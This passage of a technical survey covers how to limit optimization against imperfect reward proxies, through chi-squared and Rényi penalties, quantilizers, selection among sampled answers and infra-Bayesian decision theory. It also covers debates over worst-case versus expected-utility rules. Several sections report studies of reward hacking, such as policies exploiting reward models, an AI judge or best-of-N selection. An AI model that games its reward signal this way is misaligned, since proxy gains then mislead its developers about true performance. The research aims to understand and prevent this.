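To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring inputs to Starling found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

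These results suggest the failure is unlikely for those two models, but they are not conclusive for other reward models, especially since the tests measured scores and not errors. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure.

### Penalties that react more strongly to large changes

If an act becomes 100 times likelier, its log ratio, which KL divergence averages under the agent's policy, is only 4.6. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself minus 1, which is 99. Both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which have an order α:

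D_α(π‖B) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_B[(π/B)^α].

Rényi divergence of order α is KL divergence at order 1, log(1 + chi-squared) at order 2, and, at infinite order, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy makes any act more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a cap on this divergence, for each order above 1. The policy drops acts whose proxy value U(*a*) is below a threshold *t*, and multiplies the base probability of each remaining act by a factor proportional to (U(*a*) − *t*)^(1/(α − 1)). As α increases, these factors become more equal, and in the limit the policy is a quantilizer.

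For the 100/10/1 example with *k* = 0.99, the family gives these results:

| What the penalty or limit applies to | Factor for an act above the threshold | What must be limited under the base distribution | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | Exponential in U, with no threshold | The exponential moment of the cost | 1.90 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | Proportional to U − *t* | The average squared cost | 5.05 |
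| Rényi divergence of order 10 | Proportional to the ninth root of U − *t* | The average of *c*^(10/9) | 8.86 |
| Largest factor (quantilizer) | The same for every act | The average cost | 9.10 |

The quantilizer has an advantage in the last column because the only assumption there is a limit on average cost. A designer who could also limit the average squared error would have reason to prefer chi-squared.

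Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared from a different assumption. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation *r* above zero under the base policy. They then prove that, with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)) / *r*.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees a true gain.

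They apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, as Kosoy did for quantilizers, whereas RLHF compares action probabilities state by state. The difference matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the action probabilities but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

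| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as KL on actions | 16.94 |

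In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement comes from penalizing visits, and replacing KL with chi-squared adds little. Chi-squared matters more in the tomato game. For the language model, which gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visits, and the 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have, but they found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths.

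Zhang and colleagues tested orders 1 to 10 by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 1,500 steps. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of answers. A stronger reward model, never used in training, stood in for the true reward. Under the KL penalty, a higher proxy score did not reliably bring a higher score from the stronger model. Higher orders made the relationship steadier, and also helped when the heavy tails came from token sequences that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The accompanying theorem limits how far the proxy score can rise for a given divergence, but doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise too.

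*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some researchers argue against any KL penalty when a program can check a model's answers, because the penalty restricts exploration and uses memory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in the paper's RLHF tests and stopped models from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics problems. A policy can thus move far from its baseline without harm if the proxy is accurate where it ends up, and a penalty on distance alone does not distinguish such moves from dangerous ones.

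### Caution when choosing among finished answers

A developer can apply the same penalties without retraining by sampling many answers and choosing among them. The method of Huang and colleagues described earlier does this with the chi-squared penalty, making an answer more likely to be selected the further its score exceeds a threshold. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already used the chi-squared penalty during training.

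Imitating a penalized policy by sampling from the base model takes less computation with a chi-squared penalty than with a KL penalty. The number of samples needed is roughly the largest factor by which the policy raises any answer's probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, that is about 20 samples for chi-squared, but it can be e^20, or nearly 500 million, for KL.

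The chi-squared rule also has a better worst-case guarantee than best-of-N. If the reward model's root-mean-square error falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the shortfall from a good policy falls by a factor of 1,000 under the chi-squared rule but only by a factor of about 100 under best-of-N, even with the best N.

In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per question, the chi-squared rule's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. On school mathematics problems, with the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the chi-squared rule is too conservative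 in practice because it passes over better answers that are slightly unusual.

Soft best-of-N samples among the candidates with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores, which restores the KL tilt. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this with 75 candidate actions for robots. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

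A further option is to penalize doubtful scores directly. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, treat an answer's value as something that varies between raters and score it by

−(1/β) log E[e^(−β*R*)],

where *R* is a rater's satisfaction. This is Hansen and Sargent's penalty formula, restated for satisfaction instead of loss, with Nature changing the mix of raters. Suppose three raters give one answer 6, 6 and 0, and another answer 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, but with β = 1 the first answer scores only 1.1. The gap of 2.9 is its risk premium, and a developer can rule out answers whose premium exceeds a chosen cap. In tests on alignment benchmarks, the method reduced disagreement and the frequency of very poor results while keeping average quality competitive.

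Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use the same formula with a distribution over reward scores in place of a group of raters. Its two extremes are averaging the scores of several reward models and using only the lowest. The formula can lower an answer's score because the models disagree about it, which a penalty on distance from the baseline cannot do. If all the models make the same mistake, however, they agree on the answer and the formula doesn't lower its score.

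### Setting the strength from measured error

Every method here has a setting for how hard to optimize. Some alignment researchers use the term "soft optimization" for deliberately limiting optimization. One proposal derives how hard to optimize from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it trained on.

Such a bound on the proxy's error can supply the *k* in the quantilizer's guarantee, and the agent can then choose the policy with the highest guaranteed value. The full proposal measures error by the log loss of a distribution over possible utilities, and the best policy is often a quantilizer.

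This replaces a guess about *k* with a test on held-out cases, and it lets the agent optimize harder as its proxy improves. But unless each error is limited in size, the test can miss rare, enormous ones, as can any estimate of *k* from samples. The bound also covers only cases from the base distribution. If the task changes after the test, ordinary acts may have errors the test never measured, and the agent would still optimize as hard as the old measurement allowed.

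## An agent whose hypotheses are sets of models: infra-Bayesianism

A measured error bound applies only to cases like those already tested, and an agent may be unable to list what else could happen. Its environment may include the agent itself, as well as people and programs at least as complicated as it is. If so, no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe the whole environment. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

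Without realizability, an error about one part of the world can distort what the agent learns about another. In Daniel Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy illustrates this with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and each odd-numbered bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses, and hypothesis B does the reverse. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.37 nats per pair of bits for A and only 0.02 for B, so after 20 pairs the evidence typically favours B by about 1,000 to 1. The agent concludes that the even bits are fair and passes up bets on them that are favourable under A.

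### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. They set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), where Appel writes as Diffractor. In their theory, a hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions, and it may describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis "even bits are 0 with probability 0.6" is the set of all distributions for which this is true. It places no restriction on the odd bits, so no pattern in them can refute it.

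The agent puts prior weights on its hypotheses but not on the models inside each one. If hypothesis Γᵢ has weight *wᵢ*, the score of a policy π is

Σ *wᵢ* × (the lowest expected reward of π over the models in Γᵢ).

The agent therefore averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each.

Suppose it can bet 1 unit at even odds that an even bit will be 0. It gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that every even bit is 0, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that anything can happen. A single bet scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, so the agent declines it. If 20 such bets are coming, however, the agent can plan to bet until its first loss. This plan gains 20 under the first hypothesis and loses at most 1 under the second, so it scores 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the agent starts betting. An agent that had only the second hypothesis would never bet. (A hypothesis under which every policy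 does equally badly adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the choice.)

The agent can also combine its hypotheses into one convex set. It takes one model from each hypothesis, averages them using the prior weights, and repeats this for every possible selection. So before it has any evidence, an infra-Bayesian agent is a robust Bayes agent whose model set is this combined set.

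### How a worst-case agent abandons its plan

So far the agent has chosen a complete plan in advance. It might instead apply Bayes's rule to every model in the set after each observation, then choose the act with the best worst case. Diffractor and Kosoy use a small game to show the problem with this approach. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". One of two environments, called Copy and Reverse Heads, determines its reward, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them.

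| Coin | Agent says | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. If it lands heads, suppose the agent says "heads" with probability *q*. Before the toss, the expected reward of this plan is

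- in Copy, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *q* = 0.5 + 0.5*q*
- in Reverse Heads, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.75 − 0.5*q*.

These are equal at *q* = 1/4, which guarantees 0.625. (Diffractor and Kosoy don't let the agent randomize. Its best plan is then always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5.)

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so updating by Bayes's rule favours neither. The expected reward is now *q* in Copy and 1 − *q* in Reverse Heads, and the agent switches to *q* = 1/2. This lowers its guaranteed expected reward, as judged before the toss, to 0.5. The original plan favoured Reverse Heads because Copy already gave a high reward when the coin landed tails, but after conditioning on heads the agent no longer takes that reward into account.

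*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a starker example, similar to the earlier one of the red train. An agent sees a signal and then predicts a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The signal may be related to the quantity in any way. An agent that ignores the signal and predicts 1 is wrong a third of the time, while one that conditions every model on the signal ends up predicting by coin toss and is wrong half the time.

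They explain the conflict with two games. The original plan is right if Nature chooses a model before the signal appears, and conditioning is right if Nature chooses afterwards, so the agent has to decide which opponent it is guarding against.

The conflict disappears if the model set is "rectangular", meaning that any probabilities it allows for the signals can go with any predictions it allows after each signal. To make the coin game rectangular, we would add environments that pay like Copy after one result and like Reverse Heads after the other. Choosing *q* = 1/2 would then be best from the start, but it would guarantee only 0.5 because the agent would also have to guard against the added environments.

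### The infra-Bayesian update

Diffractor and Kosoy keep the original set and attach two numbers to each model. The weight starts at 1 and the constant at 0. After an observation, the agent does the following:

1. It adds to each model's constant the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. This is their probability under the model, times the average reward the agent's plan would have earned there, times the model's current weight.
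2. It multiplies the weight by the probability that the model gave to the observation.
3. It scores each act under each model as the weight times the expected reward given the observation, plus the constant. It then picks the act whose lowest score is highest.

After heads, the coin game looks like this:

| Model | Weight | Constant | Score if the agent says "heads" with probability *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
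| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5*q* + 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.25 |

The scores are the same as before the toss, so the agent still chooses *q* = 1/4. The full rule also rescales the weights and constants so that a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 scores 1. The agent subtracts 0.25 from each constant, then doubles the weights and constants. Both weights become 1 and the constants become 0.5 and 0. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the acts.

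The weights matter when the models disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose the observation had a 50% chance under model A and a 1% chance under model B, and the other branches would have given an average reward of 0.6 under both. The score is 0.5 × reward + 0.3 under A and 0.01 × reward + 0.594 under B. The agent's next act hardly affects the score under B, so the agent tries to raise its expected reward under A until it reaches about 0.6. Without the constants 0.3 and 0.594, B would nearly always be the worst case, even though the observation was very unlikely under it.

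In Filan's 2022 interview, Kosoy says that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update, expressed as rankings of policies. Kosoy and Appel gave it a new mathematical form and connected it to reinforcement learning.

Unlike Bayes's rule, this update requires the agent to know what it wants, because the constants are calculated from rewards. An agent whose goals change would have to recalculate them. Its best act can also depend on what it would have done in a situation that never arose. If the agent had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails, the constant for Copy would be 0, and after heads the best *q* would be 3/4. This dependence makes sense for an agent that wants to keep the guarantee it started with, but it is harder to defend if the agent has since found good reason to distrust its original judgement.

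### Careless behaviour after good luck

Sticking to a plan does little good if the plan is careless. Kosoy noticed this problem in earlier work on minimax forecasting. Suppose an agent receives $1 with an unknown probability *p*, and then chooses between another $1 and nothing. Since *p* could be zero, the most it can guarantee is $1. It can guarantee this by always taking the second dollar, or by taking it only if it didn't get the first. An agent with the latter plan turns down a free dollar after getting the first, because its guarantee is already met.

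Kosoy's remedy is a stricter rule called subagent perfect minimax. It gives every possible observation a small minimum probability, finds the best plans, and keeps only the plans that these approach as the minimum shrinks to zero. If *p* were known to be at least some small number ε, always taking the dollar would guarantee 1 + ε, while the careless plan would still guarantee only 1. Kosoy reports that a plan that meets this rule always exists and is still optimal in the worst case for the original set. Game theorists use a similar idea, subgame perfection, to exclude strategies that would be foolish in situations the players don't expect to reach.

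The infra-Bayesian update preserves the original ranking of plans, and these two plans tie, so the update alone does not remove the problem. A prior over several hypotheses can break the tie. If the agent gives any weight to the hypothesis that *p* is at least 0.1, always taking the dollar gets the higher score.

### Guarantees for learning

In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, an agent makes T decisions in a row and tries to learn which of its hypotheses is true. For each act, a hypothesis allows a convex set of distributions over what the agent will observe. In every round, Nature may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and may take everything that has happened so far into account. The regret is

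T × V − the agent's expected total reward,

where V is the highest reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee.

This is an easier standard than the regret in earlier sections, which compares the agent with the best act for the true model. Suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An agent that knows only these ranges can guarantee an expected reward of 0.4 per pull by pulling arm 2. If it always does so, it has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, even if the true probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. They chose this standard partly because, in some problems of this kind, regret against the best act in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

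Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the standard more demanding. An agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It can therefore benefit from a favourable environment if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment favourable.

The algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each act will lead to. It chooses acts so that any hypothesis that implies a much higher reward than the estimate will soon either prove right or conflict with the evidence. The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis, plus a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market's reward estimate is too high. The pessimistic bettor is necessary because a hypothesis may set only a lower bound on an arm's reward, such as 0.7. If the true reward is 0.8 and the market's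 estimate is 0.9, the estimate is too high but doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can be held to about √T in two settings. If it were exactly √T, the average shortfall per round would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The first setting is a class of bandits with linear structure, where they improve on a bound from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The second is an MDP with finitely many states, played in repeated episodes, where Nature has some freedom over each transition. The best earlier bound for the second setting grew as T^(2/3).

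These algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for a special case, with regret that also grows at about √T. In this case, the acts are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis places linear constraints on the average outcome of each act. They also showed that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so these problems probably have no fast algorithm.

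A simpler version of the method, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows how a worst-case agent can explore. The agent keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible and picks the act whose worst outcome in this region is best. It repeats that act for a block of rounds, then enlarges the region if the average result falls outside it. The region starts out too small, which makes the agent too optimistic. Each block therefore either gives roughly the reward the agent expected or leads it to enlarge the region. The agent never has to learn about possibilities that Nature doesn't use.

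### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only stateless problems, in which an act never changes the situation the agent faces next. The program stores only the corner points of each set, because the update creates no new corners. Given a single model, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits, as it should.

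Their first test of worst-case behaviour used the two arms described above, with payoff probabilities that could change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, so it could lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that was certain arm 1 was better could lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. An agent that pulled arm 2 62.5% of the time would have a lower worst-case expected regret than the infra-Bayesian agent, about 0.19 per pull, but its guaranteed reward would also be lower.

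In the second test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability was also a trap that occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm gave the reward more often, but no prior over whether the world was risky. The table shows regret compared with the best policy for the true world.

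| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did almost as badly when it explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. Its median regret was 595.2.

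These figures imply that the agent lost 9.6 on average each time it pulled the trapped arm, and 0.4 each time it pulled the worse arm in a safe world. They are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the infra-Bayesian agent typically tried the higher-paying arm once and then avoided it, whether or not it was a trap. The agent learned which arm paid more often, but used this knowledge to avoid that arm.

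The Bayesian agent failed because it gave a 1% chance to something that was true 99% of the time. Given these losses, a Bayesian agent that had identified the higher-reward arm would avoid that arm if it put the chance of a trap above about 4%, since 0.04 × 9.6 = 0.96 × 0.4. Many rough priors would therefore have protected the agent just as well.

### Environments that predict the agent

An agent cannot contain a complete model of a predictor of its behaviour, so predictors are a natural test for infra-Bayesianism. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. Taking both adds $1 to whatever the opaque box holds, but agents that do so usually find the opaque box empty.

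In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how a worst-case agent can handle a perfect predictor. The agent lets Nature choose any prediction, but assumes that it will receive an infinite reward if the prediction is false, so a false prediction is never the worst case. The worst case is then $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

Diffractor and Kosoy call this the Nirvana trick. In this form it fails for agents that randomize, because a coin toss has some chance of proving any definite prediction wrong, and that chance makes the expected reward infinite. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction they now recommend, also covers noisy predictors and related puzzles in which the agent faces the same problem repeatedly.

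Aryal and colleagues didn't need the trick, because they gave their agent a formula for how the prediction depends on its policy. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it was also given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. Any program that compared whole policies using this formula would have made the same choices.

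A stateless test also leaves out much of what infra-Bayesianism is meant to do, such as keep to a long plan as evidence arrives or learn a pattern in one part of a complicated world. Aryal and colleagues say they didn't intend the first bandit test to demonstrate learning, and that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. They list multi-step problems as future work.

### Why one maximum-entropy model is not enough

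The agent starts with a convex set, so it could find the model with the greatest generalized entropy and use that alone. In the coin game, this model (the least favourable prior) is an even mixture of Copy and Reverse Heads. The best expected reward under it is 0.625, the same as the guarantee.

After the coin lands heads, however, both answers have an expected reward of 0.5 under this mixture. Every value of *q* is now a Bayes act, including always saying "heads", which would have guaranteed only 0.25 before the toss. An agent that kept only the mixture would have to remember its original plan to have a reason to choose *q* = 1/4, whereas the constants in the infra-Bayesian update provide that reason.

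A single model also gives a definite forecast where the agent knows nothing. In one worst-case model for Grünwald and Halpern's prediction example, the signal is irrelevant to the quantity. This model leads to the right plan, but it keeps the probability that the quantity is 1 at 2/3 after the signal. If a ticket that pays 1 when the quantity is 1 were sold only after this signal, an agent with only this model would pay 0.6 for it. This is unsafe, as with bets offered only on red trains, because the signal might appear only when the quantity is 0.

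An infra-Bayesian agent still has that possibility in its set, so it declines. Kosoy makes the general point in Filan's 2022 interview that averaging over a set brings back the Bayesian's problem, because the guarantees then cover only environments that fit the average. Keeping the whole set extends the guarantee to every environment in it. The infra-Bayesian agent would decline the ticket even if it were a bargain, unless its prior gave enough weight to a hypothesis that limits how the signal and the quantity can be related.

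## Refusing favourable bets: are worst-case rules too pessimistic?

An agent that refuses a bet because it cannot rule out a bad model will sometimes refuse a favourable one. Nate Soares of MIRI examined a simple case of this in a series of posts on Knightian uncertainty. An agent knows only that the chance of heads on a coin toss is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 if it lands tails. The table shows the expected gains in cents, which stand for utilities here.

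| Chance of heads | Heads bet | Tails bet | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 16 | −6 | 10 |

An agent that maximizes its lowest expected utility refuses the heads bet when it is offered alone, because the bet could be worth −6 and refusing is worth 0. It refuses the tails bet alone for the same reason. If it is offered both bets together, it accepts and gains 10 cents for certain.

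No single probability of heads would lead a Bayesian to refuse both bets. The two expected gains always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. A Bayesian would refuse the heads bet only if the probability of heads were below about 0.455, and the tails bet only if it were above about 0.545.

The agent loses out when it judges each bet alone, so it matters how the bets arrive. If it may take either bet but not both, it can choose by tossing its own fair coin, which guarantees an expected gain of 5. If it knows that both bets are coming, it can plan to accept both.

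Suppose the bookmaker tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to offer. A plan to accept either bet is worth 5 under every model, but an agent that recalculates the worst case after the toss abandons the plan, as in the Copy and Reverse Heads game. Such an agent would rather commit before learning which bet is on offer. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this problem, but no update helps an agent that only ever hears about the heads bet.

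### The axioms behind the rule

Ellsberg's subjects also made choices that fit no single probability, and many of them stood by those choices on reflection. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior*, asked what such people could consistently believe and want. They had circulated the theorem in a 1986 working paper. In their framework, an even mixture of two acts gives, in every state of the world, a fair lottery between the results of the two acts in that state. Their main axioms are:

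- *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity.* An act whose result is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with a third act that has the same result in every state does not change their order.
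- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its choices determine the set uniquely.

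Expected utility theory requires more than certainty independence. Under its independence axiom, mixing two acts with *any* third act preserves their order. The worst-case agent violates this. It prefers refusing, worth 0, to the heads bet, whose worst value is −6. If each option is mixed evenly with the tails bet, refusing becomes half a tails bet, with a worst value of −3, while the heads bet becomes a certain gain of 5. The order reverses because the tails bet hedges the heads bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it does not allow for hedging.

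An expected-utility maximizer also satisfies all the listed axioms, with a set that contains one distribution. The two sides therefore disagree about full independence, which defenders of maxmin expected utility reject. Defenders of expected utility accept it, so they must reject any strict preference for a mixture of two equally good acts.

The theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, so it doesn't determine which set an agent should have. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 could satisfy every axiom while acting on the range from 0.46 to 0.54, and would then accept either bet.

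### The defence of expected utility

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that this rule leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which could crash, so a person following maximin would take the dull job.

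This example is an objection to a rule that ignores probabilities altogether. An agent using maxmin expected utility would take the flight if the chance of a crash is below one in a million in all its models, unless it counted death as about a million times worse than the dull job. The objection applies to maxmin expected utility only when the model set is so wide that the rule in effect ignores probabilities.

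In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, Soares argues that maxmin expected utility (MMEU) doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his example, an agent has one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A loses $1,000 with a probability of 99%, but in the worse box its rare prize is big enough to give it a higher expected value than drawer B. (That would take a prize of more than $99,200.) The MMEU agent assumes it has the worse box and opens drawer A. The rule protects the agent against uncertainty about which box it has, but not against a likely loss from the known odds inside the box.

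Soares would build caution into the utilities. If each cent lost matters more than 1.2 times as much as each cent gained, losing 50 cents hurts more than gaining 60 cents helps. An expected-utility maximizer who thinks the coin is fair then refuses each bet alone but accepts both together, because the two together cannot lose money. A preference about money can therefore reproduce Soares's coin example without a set of models.

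The shape of an agent's utility function cannot explain the choices people make between Ellsberg's urns. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the agent prefers whichever urn gives the higher chance of winning. Suspicion that whoever offers the bet may have rigged the urn could explain the choices, but subjects who can pick their own colour by coin toss have little to fear from rigging. Soares concludes that ambiguity aversion in people is a bias, though perhaps a useful one for those who are overconfident.

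Another of his examples concerns a tennis match that has already taken place. The agent has a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly if one player, Anabel, won, but it has not worked out whether the sentence is true. It might say that the sentence's probability should be either 0 or 1. A worst-case agent with these two probabilities in its set refuses to back either player, even at odds of a billion to one. Again, it would accept if it could toss a coin to choose the player. The example is still a good reason not to build the set from the probabilities that a perfect reasoner might have, because a perfect reasoner would be certain of the answer, while the agent's evidence may support something much closer to even odds.

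Complete class theorems provide a more general argument for expected utility. Under suitable conditions, if no other plan beats an agent's plan in every possible state of the world, the agent's plan maximizes expected utility for some distribution. In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Kaarel argued that this strongly favours expected utility and that nothing comparable favours its rivals. Anthony DiGiovanni, who started the discussion, replied that the theorems don't determine which distribution to use. He added that the act chosen by a worst-case rule also maximizes expected utility for some distribution, if the set of distributions is convex and the agent may randomize.

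That is true of a single choice, as the saddle point shows. Kaarel answered that it fails for preferences across several choices. In the coin example, refusing the heads bet fits a 0.45 probability of heads, and refusing the tails bet fits 0.55. Both figures lie within the agent's range, so each refusal passes I. J. Good's test on its own. The refusals look odd only as a pair, and they cost the agent money only if it faces both bets and cannot plan for them together.

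### One hopeless model

Refusing a bet costs at most the value of the bet. A model under which every act goes badly can do more damage, because it can determine the choice even though the agent can do almost nothing about it. In this invented example, model 3 is hopeless:

| Act | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 |
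| Safe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |

The worst-case rule picks the bold act, which lowers the loss by 0.1 under model 3 but raises it by 7.5 under model 2. If the agent removed model 3 from the set, the largest loss would be 10 for the bold act and 2.5 for the safe act, so it would pick the safe act. Pessimism makes the agent less careful here because the rule compares the acts by their losses under model 3, where they barely differ.

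If both acts lost exactly 100 under model 3, the rule couldn't choose between them, just as it can't rank policies when some environment gives them all zero payoff. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) report in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* that statisticians deciding from a sample whether to apply a treatment often use regret for the same reason.

### Regret and the menu

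Under the three models, the bold act has regrets of 0, 7.5 and 0, and the safe act has regrets of 2.5, 0 and 0.1. An agent that must choose one act picks the safe one. If it can randomize, it plays the bold act with probability *q*. Its regret is then 2.5(1 − *q*) under model 1 and 7.5*q* under model 2. Setting *q* = 1/4 makes these equal and lowers the worst-case regret to 1.875.

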